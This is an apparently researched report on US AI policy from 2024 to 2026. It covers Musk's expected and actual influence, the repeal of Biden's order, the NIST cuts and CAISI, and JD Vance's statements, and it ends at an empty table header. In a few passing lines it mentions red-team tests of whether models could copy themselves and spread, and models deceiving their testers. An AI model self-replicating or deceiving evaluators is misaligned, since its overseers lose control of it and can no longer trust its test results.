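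The most openly hopeful advocate was Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who leads the Future of Life Institute. At a technology conference in Lisbon the week after the election, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked him whether Musk's views could shape Trump's approach to AI. "I hope so," he said, according to Nextgov's *What Trump 2.0 means for tech and AI regulation* (2024). Tegmark wanted Musk to explain to Trump that national security would suffer if American companies built "something that we lose control over in two years". He expected this to be "just a matter of education", since leaders already disliked the idea of machines dominating them.

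The Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks' organization, was also hopeful but had more reservations. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #44*, published on November 19, predicted that Trump would probably repeal Biden's AI order immediately, but called Musk the "most prominent AI safety advocate close to Trump". It also quoted other people around Trump who had expressed concern about AI. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's choice for health secretary, wanted treaties to protect humanity, and Mike Waltz, his choice for national security advisor, had spoken of putting "some regulatory structure" around AI. Vivek Ramaswamy wanted developers to be liable for harm, which could include ordinary harms, such as those from a faulty hiring program, as well as harm from a superintelligent machine. A reader complained that the newsletter should have disclosed Hendrycks' role at xAI, since Musk's business stood to gain or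 lose from the new administration's policies.

Olson made the most specific forecast in a column that the Taipei Times (2024) printed on November 16. She predicted that if Trump rescinded Biden's order, he would replace it with "something that does not look too different", and that companies would still have to run safety checks. She also expected looser rules on what chatbots say. A few days later, Tech Policy Press published a forecast that Trump's AI strategy, under Musk's influence, would prioritize "existential risk management" alongside competition with China, deregulation and innovation.

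Many people in AI safety saw the election result as a disaster, according to Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, a newsletter essay that argued against that view. More optimistic writers on AI safety forums thought that safety proposals could survive if they appealed to national security, and that Musk might make the administration more receptive. The Center for AI Policy's *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* treated Musk as an important exception in a government that would probably do little to oversee AI.

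### How they expected it to work

The hopes depended on four assumptions, which the advocates mostly left unstated:

1. Musk's fear of AI was sincere, and he would act on it even when it conflicted with his other interests.
2. He would have Trump's ear and use it for this purpose.
3. Trump had no firm policy on AI, so a trusted adviser could supply one.
4. Republicans would accept from Musk a warning that they would dismiss from the usual AI safety groups.

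Olson defended the first assumption by arguing that Musk puts "ideology and ego before his financial interests". Her example was Twitter, which lost much of its value under him but gained him influence with Republicans. She added that he had little to gain commercially from looser AI rules, since they would help his competitors as much as xAI. The Twitter example shows Musk giving up money for political influence, but it doesn't show whether he would give up that influence for AI safety. Tegmark's example, SB 1047, was more relevant. He told Davies (2024), in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, that Musk "put his money where his mouth was" by supporting the bill when Altman and Google did not.

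Musk was at Trump's side for much of the transition, and Trump called him "a new star" in his victory speech. But the advocates had little evidence about whether Musk would use that access to talk about AI.

Olson noted that Trump had said little about AI during the campaign, and thought this might let advisers steer the policy. But Trump had suggested a direction by promising to repeal Biden's order and telling the *Impaulsive* podcast in June that "we have to take the lead over China."

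The fourth assumption was probably the best reason to want Musk in particular. Many AI safety groups had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Quach reported that the Center for AI Safety had received millions of dollars from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook cofounder and major funder of the movement. Republicans could easily dismiss such groups as outsiders with a cause, but they could hardly dismiss Musk that way after he had spent over $100 million to elect their candidate.

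Polling offered some evidence that Musk could have argued for AI safety without alienating Trump's supporters. In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, 62 percent of voters wanted the administration to focus on Musk's AI proposals and 11 percent preferred Andreessen's, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. Among Republicans, 76 percent preferred Musk's views. Few voters can have known either man's proposals in detail, so the answers must have depended heavily on how the pollsters described the proposals and on how Republicans felt about Musk.

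The plan depended on all four assumptions being true. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the plan would have had a 24 percent chance of success. An advocate could therefore be fairly confident about every step and still be wrong to expect success. These numbers are only an illustration, and Tegmark and Olson did not put a probability on Musk's influence.

### Doubts before the inauguration

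Almost everyone expected Trump to keep his promise to repeal Biden's order. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2024) three days after the election considered that promise his clearest signal on AI. Tegmark was not very troubled, because he regarded the order as "quite weak regulation" and hoped for binding national standards. He was therefore counting on Musk to win much stronger rules than those Trump had promised to abolish.

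Musk also had rivals for Trump's attention. Chloe Autio, an AI policy consultant, told Fortune she wondered how Trump's circle would function with "so many powerful men with egos" advising him. Andreessen and Horowitz had cited Biden's order as a reason for supporting Trump, so they too had a claim on Trump, and they favored deregulation. Tegmark told Davies it would "make a big difference" whether Trump listened to Musk or to the Republican instinct against all regulation.

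Other doubts concerned Musk's businesses. Ryan Mac, a New York Times reporter who spoke at the Lisbon conference, said that Tesla and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, faced at least 20 federal investigations between them. He worried that Musk could influence the agencies that regulated them. In December, Fortune's *Elon Musk’s budget-cutter-in-chief role for Trump is a ‘dangerous combination’* (2024) also raised concerns about conflicts of interest. With so much to ask of the government for his companies, Musk had a reason not to use his influence on AI safety, which would not benefit them.

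Relying on one patron was also risky. Axios warned on November 18 that Trump's favors were "fickle" and that Musk might already be overplaying his hand. If the two men fell out, a cause that Republicans associated with Musk could suffer too. In July, after Trump chose Vance as his running mate, the Center for AI Safety had argued for keeping AI safety bipartisan. It cited a poll in which majorities of both parties preferred a careful approach to AI over a race to be first.

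Hendrycks also had a possible route to the new government that did not depend on Musk. In November he became an adviser to Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that he would earn $12 a year there, compared with $1 at xAI, and hold no equity in either company. Scale's managing director, Michael Kratsios, had been chief technology officer in Trump's first administration and was reportedly working on the transition. Goldman, however, presented the appointment mainly as a way for Scale to strengthen its own ties to the government.

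### What they asked for and what happened

The first formal request was a petition that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, started in November. It asked Trump to make Musk his special adviser on AI, a new position, and the group hoped for 10,000 signatures within a month. MacKenzie's *New Campaign Calls for Musk’s Appointment as Advisor on AI* quotes Satya Thallam, the group's head of government affairs, as saying there was "no one better positioned" to guide the administration. The petition also called for "proper mechanisms" to deal with Musk's conflicts of interest, according to The Hill's *Petition urges Trump to make Musk special adviser on AI*.

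Trump created a senior AI post but gave it to Sacks. Musk went to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body for cutting federal spending and staff. The advocates had been right that Trump would want a prominent technology investor to run AI policy, but Sacks regarded their warnings as scaremongering.

Other appointments were similar. Sriram Krishnan, the new AI policy adviser, had recently been a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Andreessen was reportedly helping to choose staff across the administration. Kratsios returned to government as head of the White House science and technology office. Transformer noted Kratsios's close ties to Thiel and called the result "close to a worst-case scenario for AI safety".

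As Trump took office, Transformer also called on Musk to push for the appointment of competent people who took catastrophic risks seriously, and to spend much of his own time on AI policy, perhaps by taking over the AI half of Sacks' job. Sacks kept the job, and Musk remained at DOGE.

Trump then revoked Biden's order on his first day without requiring safety checks in its place, so Olson's main forecast was wrong. Her prediction about chatbots was closer, since Trump issued the "woke AI" order in July. Tech Policy Press was right about China, deregulation and innovation, but wrong about the priority that depended most on Musk.

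By February, Musk's own team had become part of the threat to what remained of Biden's safety policy. Fortune (2025) reported on February 20 that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the AI Safety Institute, as part of cuts led by DOGE. The institute survived, although Fortune had concluded that it was "effectively done for", and the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, according to Platformer.

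### Whether Musk tried in private

No public account from these months seems to describe Musk warning Trump about extinction or the loss of human control. Transformer reported that Musk did not appear to have posted about AI policy between the election and the inauguration.

This shows only that Musk had no visible effect. The two men talked often and in private, so he may have raised the subject and lost the argument, or helped to prevent something worse. The safety institute survived, but nothing suggests that he intervened to save it, and DOGE was helping to make the cuts that endangered it.

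Musk's reaction to Stargate makes it less likely that his public silence was a tactic to protect his access, which an adviser can lose by criticizing the president. Stargate was a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build AI infrastructure, which Trump announced in his first days back in office. Olson wrote that Musk stayed quiet about it, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #46* reported on January 23 that he had attacked it on X, claiming that the partners didn't "actually have the money". So he was willing to embarrass Trump over a project that would help OpenAI, his rival. His reported complaint was about the financing and did not mention the danger of building AI faster.

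### What the hopeful wrote afterward

Olson changed her mind within about ten weeks. In November she had expected Musk's ideology to outweigh his financial interests, but in January she wrote that his silence showed that his priorities were "political capital" and his businesses. She did not mention her earlier forecast. The Center for AI Safety's January newsletter reported the repeal of Biden's order but did not mention the hopes it had published two months earlier, and it referred to Musk only in connection with Stargate. Tegmark does not seem to have published a reassessment at the time.

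Transformer was the most direct. It acknowledged that "some hoped" Musk would restrain the AI companies, but said the opposite had happened. It doubted that he lacked influence and thought he was more likely focused on other priorities. It argued that if he really believed AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction, everything else he cared about mattered less, and neglecting AI policy was "a stunning abdication of responsibility". Some hope remained as late as April 17, when a photo caption in an essay by Hausenloy (2025) raised the question of whether Musk was "a moderating influence?"

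Transformer's argument is strong, but it overlooks that the effort a danger deserves depends on how much a person thinks he can reduce it, as well as on its size. Musk, who described himself in 2018 as fatalistic about AI, could have kept his estimate of the risk and still thought that cutting federal spending was a better use of his time. That would be a questionable judgment for someone with direct access to the president, but it would not prove that his fear was insincere.

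Musk had sometimes acted on his beliefs about AI. According to Time, Hendrycks, then a doctoral student, predicted on an online forum in 2021 that Musk would rejoin "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023, the year Musk launched xAI. But xAI gave Musk a business and a way to compete with OpenAI as well as a chance to act on his fears. Lobbying Trump for safety rules would have used up time and goodwill, and could have led to new obligations for xAI. The advocates knew how dangerous Musk thought AI was, but they had much less evidence of what he would give up to make it safer. The best evidence by mid-November 2024 was that he had backed Trump without publicly asking for any AI policy in return, and had then accepted a job cutting the government.

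## 2025: the removal of federal AI rules and Musk's response

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda that he canceled in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). He justified the cancellations as a group by objecting to diversity programs, open borders, inflation and "climate extremism", and gave no specific reason for ending the AI order.

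### What the repeal ended

The government lost its legal basis for requiring developers to report on their training plans, model weights and red-team results, and for requiring owners of large computing clusters to report them. The Biden White House had told the Commerce Department to "require" these reports under the Defense Production Act, so Olson's claim that Biden's order could not legally force companies to do anything is wrong about the reports. According to the law firm Covington & Burling, the department had already issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced plans for a standing rule, which the department does not seem to have finished before Trump took office.

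The red-team results were the part closest to Musk's own fears. They included any tests a company had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real events, or copy itself and spread. A model spreading by itself is one of the standard scenarios for losing control of AI.

Agencies had largely carried out other parts of the order before its repeal. Biden had given them between 90 and 270 days for many of their studies and guidelines, and those deadlines had passed by the summer of 2024. The repeal had the most effect on duties that were supposed to continue.

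Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The first order had already ended the safety testing requirements, though Platformer credits the second with effectively ending them. Trump did not ask for anything to replace the safety reports. The second order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance", and write an action plan within 180 days. Trump also wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Musk had been complaining about such bias for two years.

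Musk was by then a White House adviser with direct access to Trump. Olson, writing that week, found him "conspicuously silent" about the repeal.

### The cuts at the standards agency

The repeal left the AI Safety Institute in place, but DOGE's staff cuts at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), threatened it. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on February 19 that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor subsidy program, and described the safety institute as "gutted". The institute had already lost its leader that month, and its staff had been left out of the international AI summit in Paris.

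The plan was to dismiss probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weak job protection. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were probably probationary. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported on the same day that officials had not settled the final number. NIST dismissed 73 probationary staff on March 3, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Axios (2025). Of these, 42 worked on semiconductors, and none were technical staff. The dismissals affected about 2 percent of the agency's roughly 3,400 employees, compared with about 15 percent in the February plan.

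DOGE selected staff for dismissal by length of service, regardless of their work, which suggests indifference to federal AI testing more than hostility to it. Musk could have asked for an exemption for one small office at almost no political risk. He may have done so, since the technical staff kept their jobs and nobody has publicly explained why, but there is no evidence that he intervened.

### From safety institute to CAISI

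On June 3 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out more moderate plans. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead evaluations of whether their models could endanger national security. It would also look for hidden malicious behavior in foreign systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

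MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had petitioned for Musk to become Trump's AI adviser, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. Both readings have some merit. The institute had always depended on developers' cooperation, so it lost no power to compel them. But Lutnick's department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples did not include the loss of human control that Musk had warned about, which nobody can yet demonstrate.

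### The ban on state laws and Musk's break with Trump

In May, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill. With some exceptions, the ban covered laws that regulated AI models or automated decisions, and it would have blocked a law like SB 1047, which Musk had endorsed nine months earlier. The House passed the bill on May 22, about a week before Musk left the government. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas then rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, but he could not keep Republicans united behind it, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

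Musk was fighting the same bill for most of that time. On June 3, the day of Lutnick's announcement, he called it a "disgusting abomination", and two days later he and Trump were insulting each other online. His main complaint was that the bill would greatly increase the federal debt. Trump claimed that Musk was really upset about losing support for electric cars. Trump had also just withdrawn his nomination of Musk's ally Jared Isaacman to lead NASA. The break was about the budget, and probably also some business and personal grievances, but AI safety was not a visible part of it.

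This episode is the most revealing of the year because Musk had an obvious opportunity to oppose a ban on state regulation of frontier AI. He was out of office, had already lost Trump's favor, and was telling Republicans to reject the bill that contained the ban. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued against the ban in The New York Times on June 5. Musk's best-known attacks on the bill were about debt and, later, its treatment of newer industries. If he also criticized the ban, he did so far less prominently.

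Musk may not have known about the ban at first. He said nobody had shown him the bill, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, admitted afterward that she had missed the AI clause. But by late June the ban was one of the most disputed parts of the bill, and Musk was still attacking the rest of it.

### The Action Plan and the December order

The White House published its action plan, *Winning the AI Race*, on July 23 under the January order on removing barriers (Skadden, 2025). McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes the plan's three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy, and its stated aim of removing "red tape and onerous regulation". The plan also recommends that agencies steer AI money away from states with burdensome rules. Trump signed the "woke AI" order the same day. He also revoked an order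 on AI infrastructure that Biden had issued in his last week in office, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

Yet the plan also included much that safety advocates had wanted. It assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including whether they could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also recommended federal research into how AI systems reach their answers and how to control them, so federal policy still addressed Musk's concern.

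On biosecurity, the plan was stricter than Biden's order in one respect. Companies that manufacture DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and Biden had wanted federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that did. He had allowed a supplier's own attestation as proof. The plan kept the funding condition but called for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. These were recommendations that agencies still had to carry out.

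Trump ended the mandatory reporting system in 2025 and did not replace it that year. Federal AI testing continued with developers' consent.

After the Senate's vote, Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. On December 11 he signed the order on a national AI policy, whose text in the Federal Register sets out several ways of doing this:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
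- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or agreeing not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
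- White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state laws at odds with the policy.

The order did not cancel any state law by itself. Trump promised that the draft bill would spare state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI, but he did not list frontier safety. The exemptions applied only to the proposed bill, not to the lawsuits. A new federal reporting duty could come only from the communications commission's proceeding, though the commission only had to decide whether to adopt one.

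Musk's company xAI moved in the same direction that same month when it sued California over its training-data law, also arguing that the Constitution did not allow the state to force the disclosure. The lawsuit is better evidence of his position than his failure to post. Olson documented his silence in January, but that alone does not show that he said nothing about federal AI policy for the rest of the year.

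### The odds he gave in public

Musk kept talking about the danger. In October 2024 he told an investment conference in Riyadh that there was a chance of "10 to 20 percent" that AI "goes bad", according to The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*. On February 28, 2025, nine days after the news of the planned cuts at NIST, he put the chance of annihilation at "only" 20 percent on Joe Rogan's podcast, according to Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)*, an unofficial collection of quotations. He expected AI to become smarter than any human within a year or two and smarter than all humans combined by about 2029 or 2030.

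In a White House interview that premiered on March 17, Cruz asked Musk how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". In Singju Post's (2025) transcript, Musk answers "Likely, maybe 10%" and gives a time frame of ten years. The Spectator quotes him as saying "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", in five to ten years. The Spectator's version is probably closer to what he said, because he put the chance of a good outcome at 80 to 90 percent in the next sentence of the transcript and in his other interviews.

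Later that year, at X Takeover, a gathering of Tesla fans, he repeated that AI was 80 or 90 percent likely to be "awesome" and put the chance of a situation "like Terminator" at about 10 percent, according to PolitiQuote's *I think it's 80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome*. Musk's risk estimates describe slightly different disasters, and he did not explain how he reached any of them. They are better read as a rough, settled opinion than as a calculation, though that opinion did not soften when he joined the government or when he left it.

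Even a 10 percent chance of extinction, taken literally, means an expected loss of about 800 million lives. In the Cruz interview, Musk spent much more time on unused software licenses and surplus government credit cards than on this risk. When Cruz said he would prefer American killer robots to Chinese ones, Musk replied that America would probably win the race and that the outcome would depend on who controlled the AI chip factories.

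### Possible reasons for his silence

Musk's work at DOGE is the most obvious explanation for why he did not defend the safety reports in the first five months. He told Cruz he expected to save a trillion dollars in the next fiscal year, and he believed he was receiving death threats because the work was succeeding. That work may have left him little time for AI policy, but he found time to attack Stargate in January, and a post defending the reports would have taken no longer.

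Musk may have thought that he could not change the policy. Trump had promised the repeal for over a year, and Sacks had the AI job. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Musk had tried to derail an OpenAI data center deal in Abu Dhabi unless xAI could take part, and the deal went ahead without xAI. If that report is right, his influence on AI had limits, but he was willing to use it when his own company stood to gain. Expecting to fail also would not explain his public silence well, because by his own account he had signed the pause letter without expecting anyone to agree to it.

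Fear of losing Trump's favor fits Musk's response from January to May fairly well, since his companies depended on federal contracts and regulators and he had a position to protect. It does not fit June, when he gave up that favor in a dispute over the budget. He may have wanted it back later, which could explain some caution in the second half of the year.

The remaining possibility is that Musk agreed with much of what Trump was doing. He repeated his misgendering scenario to Rogan and added that an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" would make life miserable. His remedy for both was still the truth-seeking AI he was building. Someone who sees the danger this way might not think that losing Biden's order made AI less safe, since the order combined safety reports with equity policies. This explanation is harder to reconcile with Musk's support for SB 1047, which had no equity policies.

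Musk probably responded as he did more because he agreed with removing the rules and gave the issue low priority than because he feared Trump. The main evidence is how he behaved in June. Fatalism may also have contributed. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it were not, he would like to be alive to see it happen. Fortune (2025) covered the launch, which came within days of Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

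Musk discussed his time in government in an interview with the podcaster Katie Miller that premiered on December 10, the day before Trump signed the order against state laws. Singju Post's *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025) summarizes his explanation of why he would not do DOGE again and how corrupt interests resist when someone cuts off their money. In 2026 an interviewer from The Economist reminded him that he had asked for a slowdown in 2023 and said he now seemed very relaxed. According to a machine transcript on Cockatoo, Musk replied that he was just one of "like 500 people" who signed the pause letter. The true number was much higher. He added that he still thought there was a risk.

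## JD Vance on the dangers of AI and on regulating it, 2024–2026

Vance, who stayed in the government after Musk left in May 2025, had been wary of AI regulation since before he joined Trump's ticket. Axios (2024) reported on July 11, 2024, that Vance, then a senator from Ohio, was skeptical of AI rules because he thought they would entrench the biggest technology companies. Trump chose him as his running mate four days later. Axios already considered Vance a leading contender, so he had some reason to echo the new Republican platform. But he has kept making this argument about entrenchment to very different audiences, and it has changed less than anything else he says about AI.

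### The Senate hearing of July 2024

Vance made his remarks while questioning Morgan Reed, who represented smaller app developers, at a hearing on privacy. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he began with a danger he took seriously, that more believable chatbots could help predators reach children online. He then worried that this "legitimate concern" would justify premature rules that "entrench the tech incumbents" and keep out newcomers. He said he had noticed that the heads of large technology companies often came to Congress to describe terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation. Reed agreed that companies with plenty of money for compliance normally did this.

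Vance again makes the regulatory capture argument, citing the companies' own requests for regulation as evidence, but the same reasoning can also favor regulation. Within weeks OpenAI, Google and Meta were all opposing SB 1047, which by Vance's reasoning should have counted in the bill's favor.

He finished by asking which states had handled data privacy well. He said states sometimes do something smart and sometimes something "very stupid", and that Congress could learn from both before it imposed a national system "without any experience". This reasoning applies at least as well to AI, where nobody has much experience, and it is hard to reconcile with the administration's later efforts to stop states from regulating AI before Congress had passed its own law.

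### Paris, February 2025

Vance gave the first major policy speech of his vice presidency at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. The summit was a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting where Musk had proposed a referee. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety" (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, 2025). He refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025).

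Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists Vance's four priorities: making American AI the world's standard, keeping regulation light, keeping AI free of ideological bias, and ensuring that its growth benefits workers. He promised to include workers in the government's major decisions about AI. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* quotes him as saying that AI "will never replace human beings", a more categorical claim about jobs than he would make later.

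The American Bazaar quotes Vance's warning in the speech that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda. These dangers all came from foreign governments. He proposed protecting American AI and chips from theft, but no duties for American developers.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised Vance in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* for rejecting the precautionary principle, which holds that a new technology should be shown to be safe before people use it, in favor of "permissionless innovation". That is a good description of the speech but a less accurate one of Vance himself. As a senator he had been willing to regulate banks and railroads. Three months after Paris he said in an interview that the market "is a tool, but it is not the purpose of American politics", according to TaxProf Blog's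 *NY Times*. Someone who believes this can't oppose AI rules merely because they interfere with the market, and needs a reason specific to AI.

### The reply to a Catholic journalist

A journalist at the National Catholic Register noticed the same tension. Vance had complained in Paris that conferences on new technology tend to be "too risk averse" (Turning Point USA, *Vice President JD Vance Speaks at AI Summit in Paris*). The journalist wrote on X that this seemed at odds with Vance's reputation as a "religious populist", and suggested that Vance might clash with Musk. Vance replied on February 12, when fewer than 2,000 people had seen the post.

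National Catholic Register's *Vance Takes to ‘Catholic Twitter’ to Defend Position on AI Deregulations* (2025) gives most of his answer. He said that talk of a civil war between populists and "techies" was overstated, though they had some real differences. He attributed his views on immigration and offshoring to his dislike of replacing American workers with cheap labor, and his views on technology to his support for productivity gains. He called AI's risks "1) overstated or 2) difficult to avoid". He considered consumer fraud a valid reason to worry about safety, but said the problem would be much worse if a rival country were six months ahead in AI.

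This reply is the most compact statement of his position, but it has two weaknesses. Fraud is a poor example of a problem that depends on national leadership, because Americans can use American models to defraud other Americans whatever China does. The difficulty of avoiding a danger also does not justify doing less about it. People cannot prevent hurricanes, for example, but they use building codes to limit the damage. The reply makes sense for harms that a society can absorb while it keeps growing, which suggests that Vance was thinking of harms on that scale.

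It also left the Catholic objection unanswered. The Vatican had warned that AI "requires careful regulation", and Pope Francis had asked for safeguards in a message to the same Paris summit. Vance promised to say more, and the Register expected him to address the Church's concerns then.

### The interview in Rome

Vance said more that May in an interview in Rome with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, just after meeting the new pope, Leo XIV. Douthat had just published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the work on *AI 2027*.

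In Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Vance said he had read that scenario, but he did not say he expected it to come true. He was fairly relaxed about employment because he thought new technology disrupts jobs but more often makes workers more productive than it replaces them. He was more worried about how AI would affect people's private lives. Young people were already dating less and spending more time alone, and he feared millions of teenagers would form attachments to chatbots that did not serve their interests or that made ordinary human company seem disappointing.

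Douthat then asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves enslaved to Chinese AI. He also said that the Church, unlike the American government, was equipped to provide full moral leadership through the changes AI would bring.

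Vance's answer about a pause is probably his most important statement on the subject, because he did not reject the idea outright. He treated it as a problem of coordination with China, which leaves open what he would do if China also agreed to stop. But the question was about machines escaping control, and he answered by describing a different danger, American subjection to another country. His next point concerned a third danger and the role of the Church, whose priests and bishops may be able to help a lonely teenager but can't tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

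His optimism about jobs drew a conservative objection. Vance had used self-driving trucks as his example. City Journal quotes his prediction that drivers would sleep more and spend their time on "the last mile of delivery" instead of "staring at a highway for 13 hours a day". He thought they would be safer and better paid. Brad Wilcox, a scholar of the family, regards AI as a "looming threat" to truck drivers. In a report with Grant Martsolf, he called trucking the best private industry for working-class people to form married families. City Journal sides with Vance, arguing that AI can take over the long highway stretches while people handle city streets and loading docks closer to home.

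Vance could be right about the drivers who keep their jobs, but it is harder to say how many will. If a machine does most of the driving, the industry needs fewer human hours per load, and total employment holds up only if cheaper freight leads companies to ship much more. Wilcox's point should matter to Vance in particular, because he told Douthat in the same interview that politics should help people earn enough to support a family.

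### The May order and the pope's encyclical

In May 2026 the White House put on hold an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. Semafor reported that the industry's lobbying against the order worked because Musk and others could appeal to officials who wanted faster AI development, including staff in the vice president's office. This is weak evidence about Vance, because the sources are anonymous and he may not share his staff's views, but it is consistent with what he had said publicly about safety rules since 2024.

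On May 25 Pope Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical in which he called for international regulation of AI and warned of "new forms of slavery". Vance praised it the next day in an interview with NBC News. *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "if we make it through this successfully", it will be largely because the pope and the Church provided moral leadership. Vance compared Leo to Leo XIII, who responded to the upheavals of the industrial age.

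Scanlon (2026), in *Vance says Pope Leo’s new encyclical ‘sounds very profound’*, reported that Vance had seen only "bits and pieces" of the encyclical and some news coverage. Vance was glad that the pope was helping to "update" just war doctrine, the Church's conditions for a morally justified war, to take account of new technology. Leo had gone further, writing that the theory "is now outdated" and that dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness were far better tools than force. He also asked for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare.

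Vance endorsed one such constraint in general terms that year, when he told Air Force Academy graduates that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines", as Axios reported. On its face, this principle would rule out weapons that choose and kill their targets without a person's approval. It does not settle whether formal approval is enough when a commander approves hundreds of machine-selected targets in an hour.

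### September 2026 and after the midterms

By September the heads of the AI companies were themselves asking for a slower pace, and Vance refused. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he called their requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and told Americans that they "should not be scared". He had made the same argument in July 2024, but the "Trojan horse" label was new, and Sacks had used it a month before Vance did.

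Vance sounded much less reassuring on a Christian podcast at about the same time. When the host, Bryce Crawford, asked him about the end times, Vance said he would not be "shocked if the Antichrist was walking among us", then described the "spiritual dark energy" he sensed around some AI companies. He was also troubled by a burial ceremony, which Axios suggested may have been the funeral that fans held in 2025 for Claude 3 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic model. Vance was uneasy about the companies and their admirers, whereas Thiel is uneasy about the people who want to restrain them. Vance drew no conclusions about policy from his unease.

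IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reported that at the end of the month Vance dismissed fears that AI would seize nuclear weapons and unleash killer robots, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. He did warn that frontier models already posed significant cybersecurity risks. Musk, by contrast, had put the chance of a situation like *Terminator* at about 10 percent the year before.

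Vance returned to AI in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on December 1, four weeks after Republicans did badly in the midterm elections. He told the students that God had given dominion over the earth to man, not to "a machine", according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*. He said superintelligence, by then the administration's official term for AI, would be "just fine" as long as people remembered that "man must be in control of the robots".

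Vance illustrated this warning with censorship, although it sounds like a warning about losing control of AI. He said the administration had governed the technology accordingly and that censorship on social media was at an all-time low. He asked Congress to protect free speech by law, saying that otherwise the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history. The danger he described was that the other party would use AI against its opponents when in government, and Congress could remove that danger without making AI systems any easier to control.

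A law that stops officials from using AI to censor people restrains the government and may leave developers alone, so The New Republic had weak grounds for calling it contradictory to regulate AI while letting it spread unchecked. The magazine also called this the first time Vance had come out in favor of free speech in the context of AI, but in Paris he had already condemned content moderation as "authoritarian censorship".

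The speech's more novel points were economic. CNews' *Вице-президент США* (2026), a report in Russian, reports that Vance said robots would not take everyone's job but could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country, and that AI could produce extreme inequality as well as great prosperity. He said the outcome would depend on Americans' own decisions and, in CNews' paraphrase, on whose interests government regulation served. If that paraphrase is accurate, his position had moved some way since Paris, where he mainly wanted less regulation.

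### The dangers he names and the remedies he offers

| Danger | Where Vance raised it | Remedy he attached to it |
|---|---|---|
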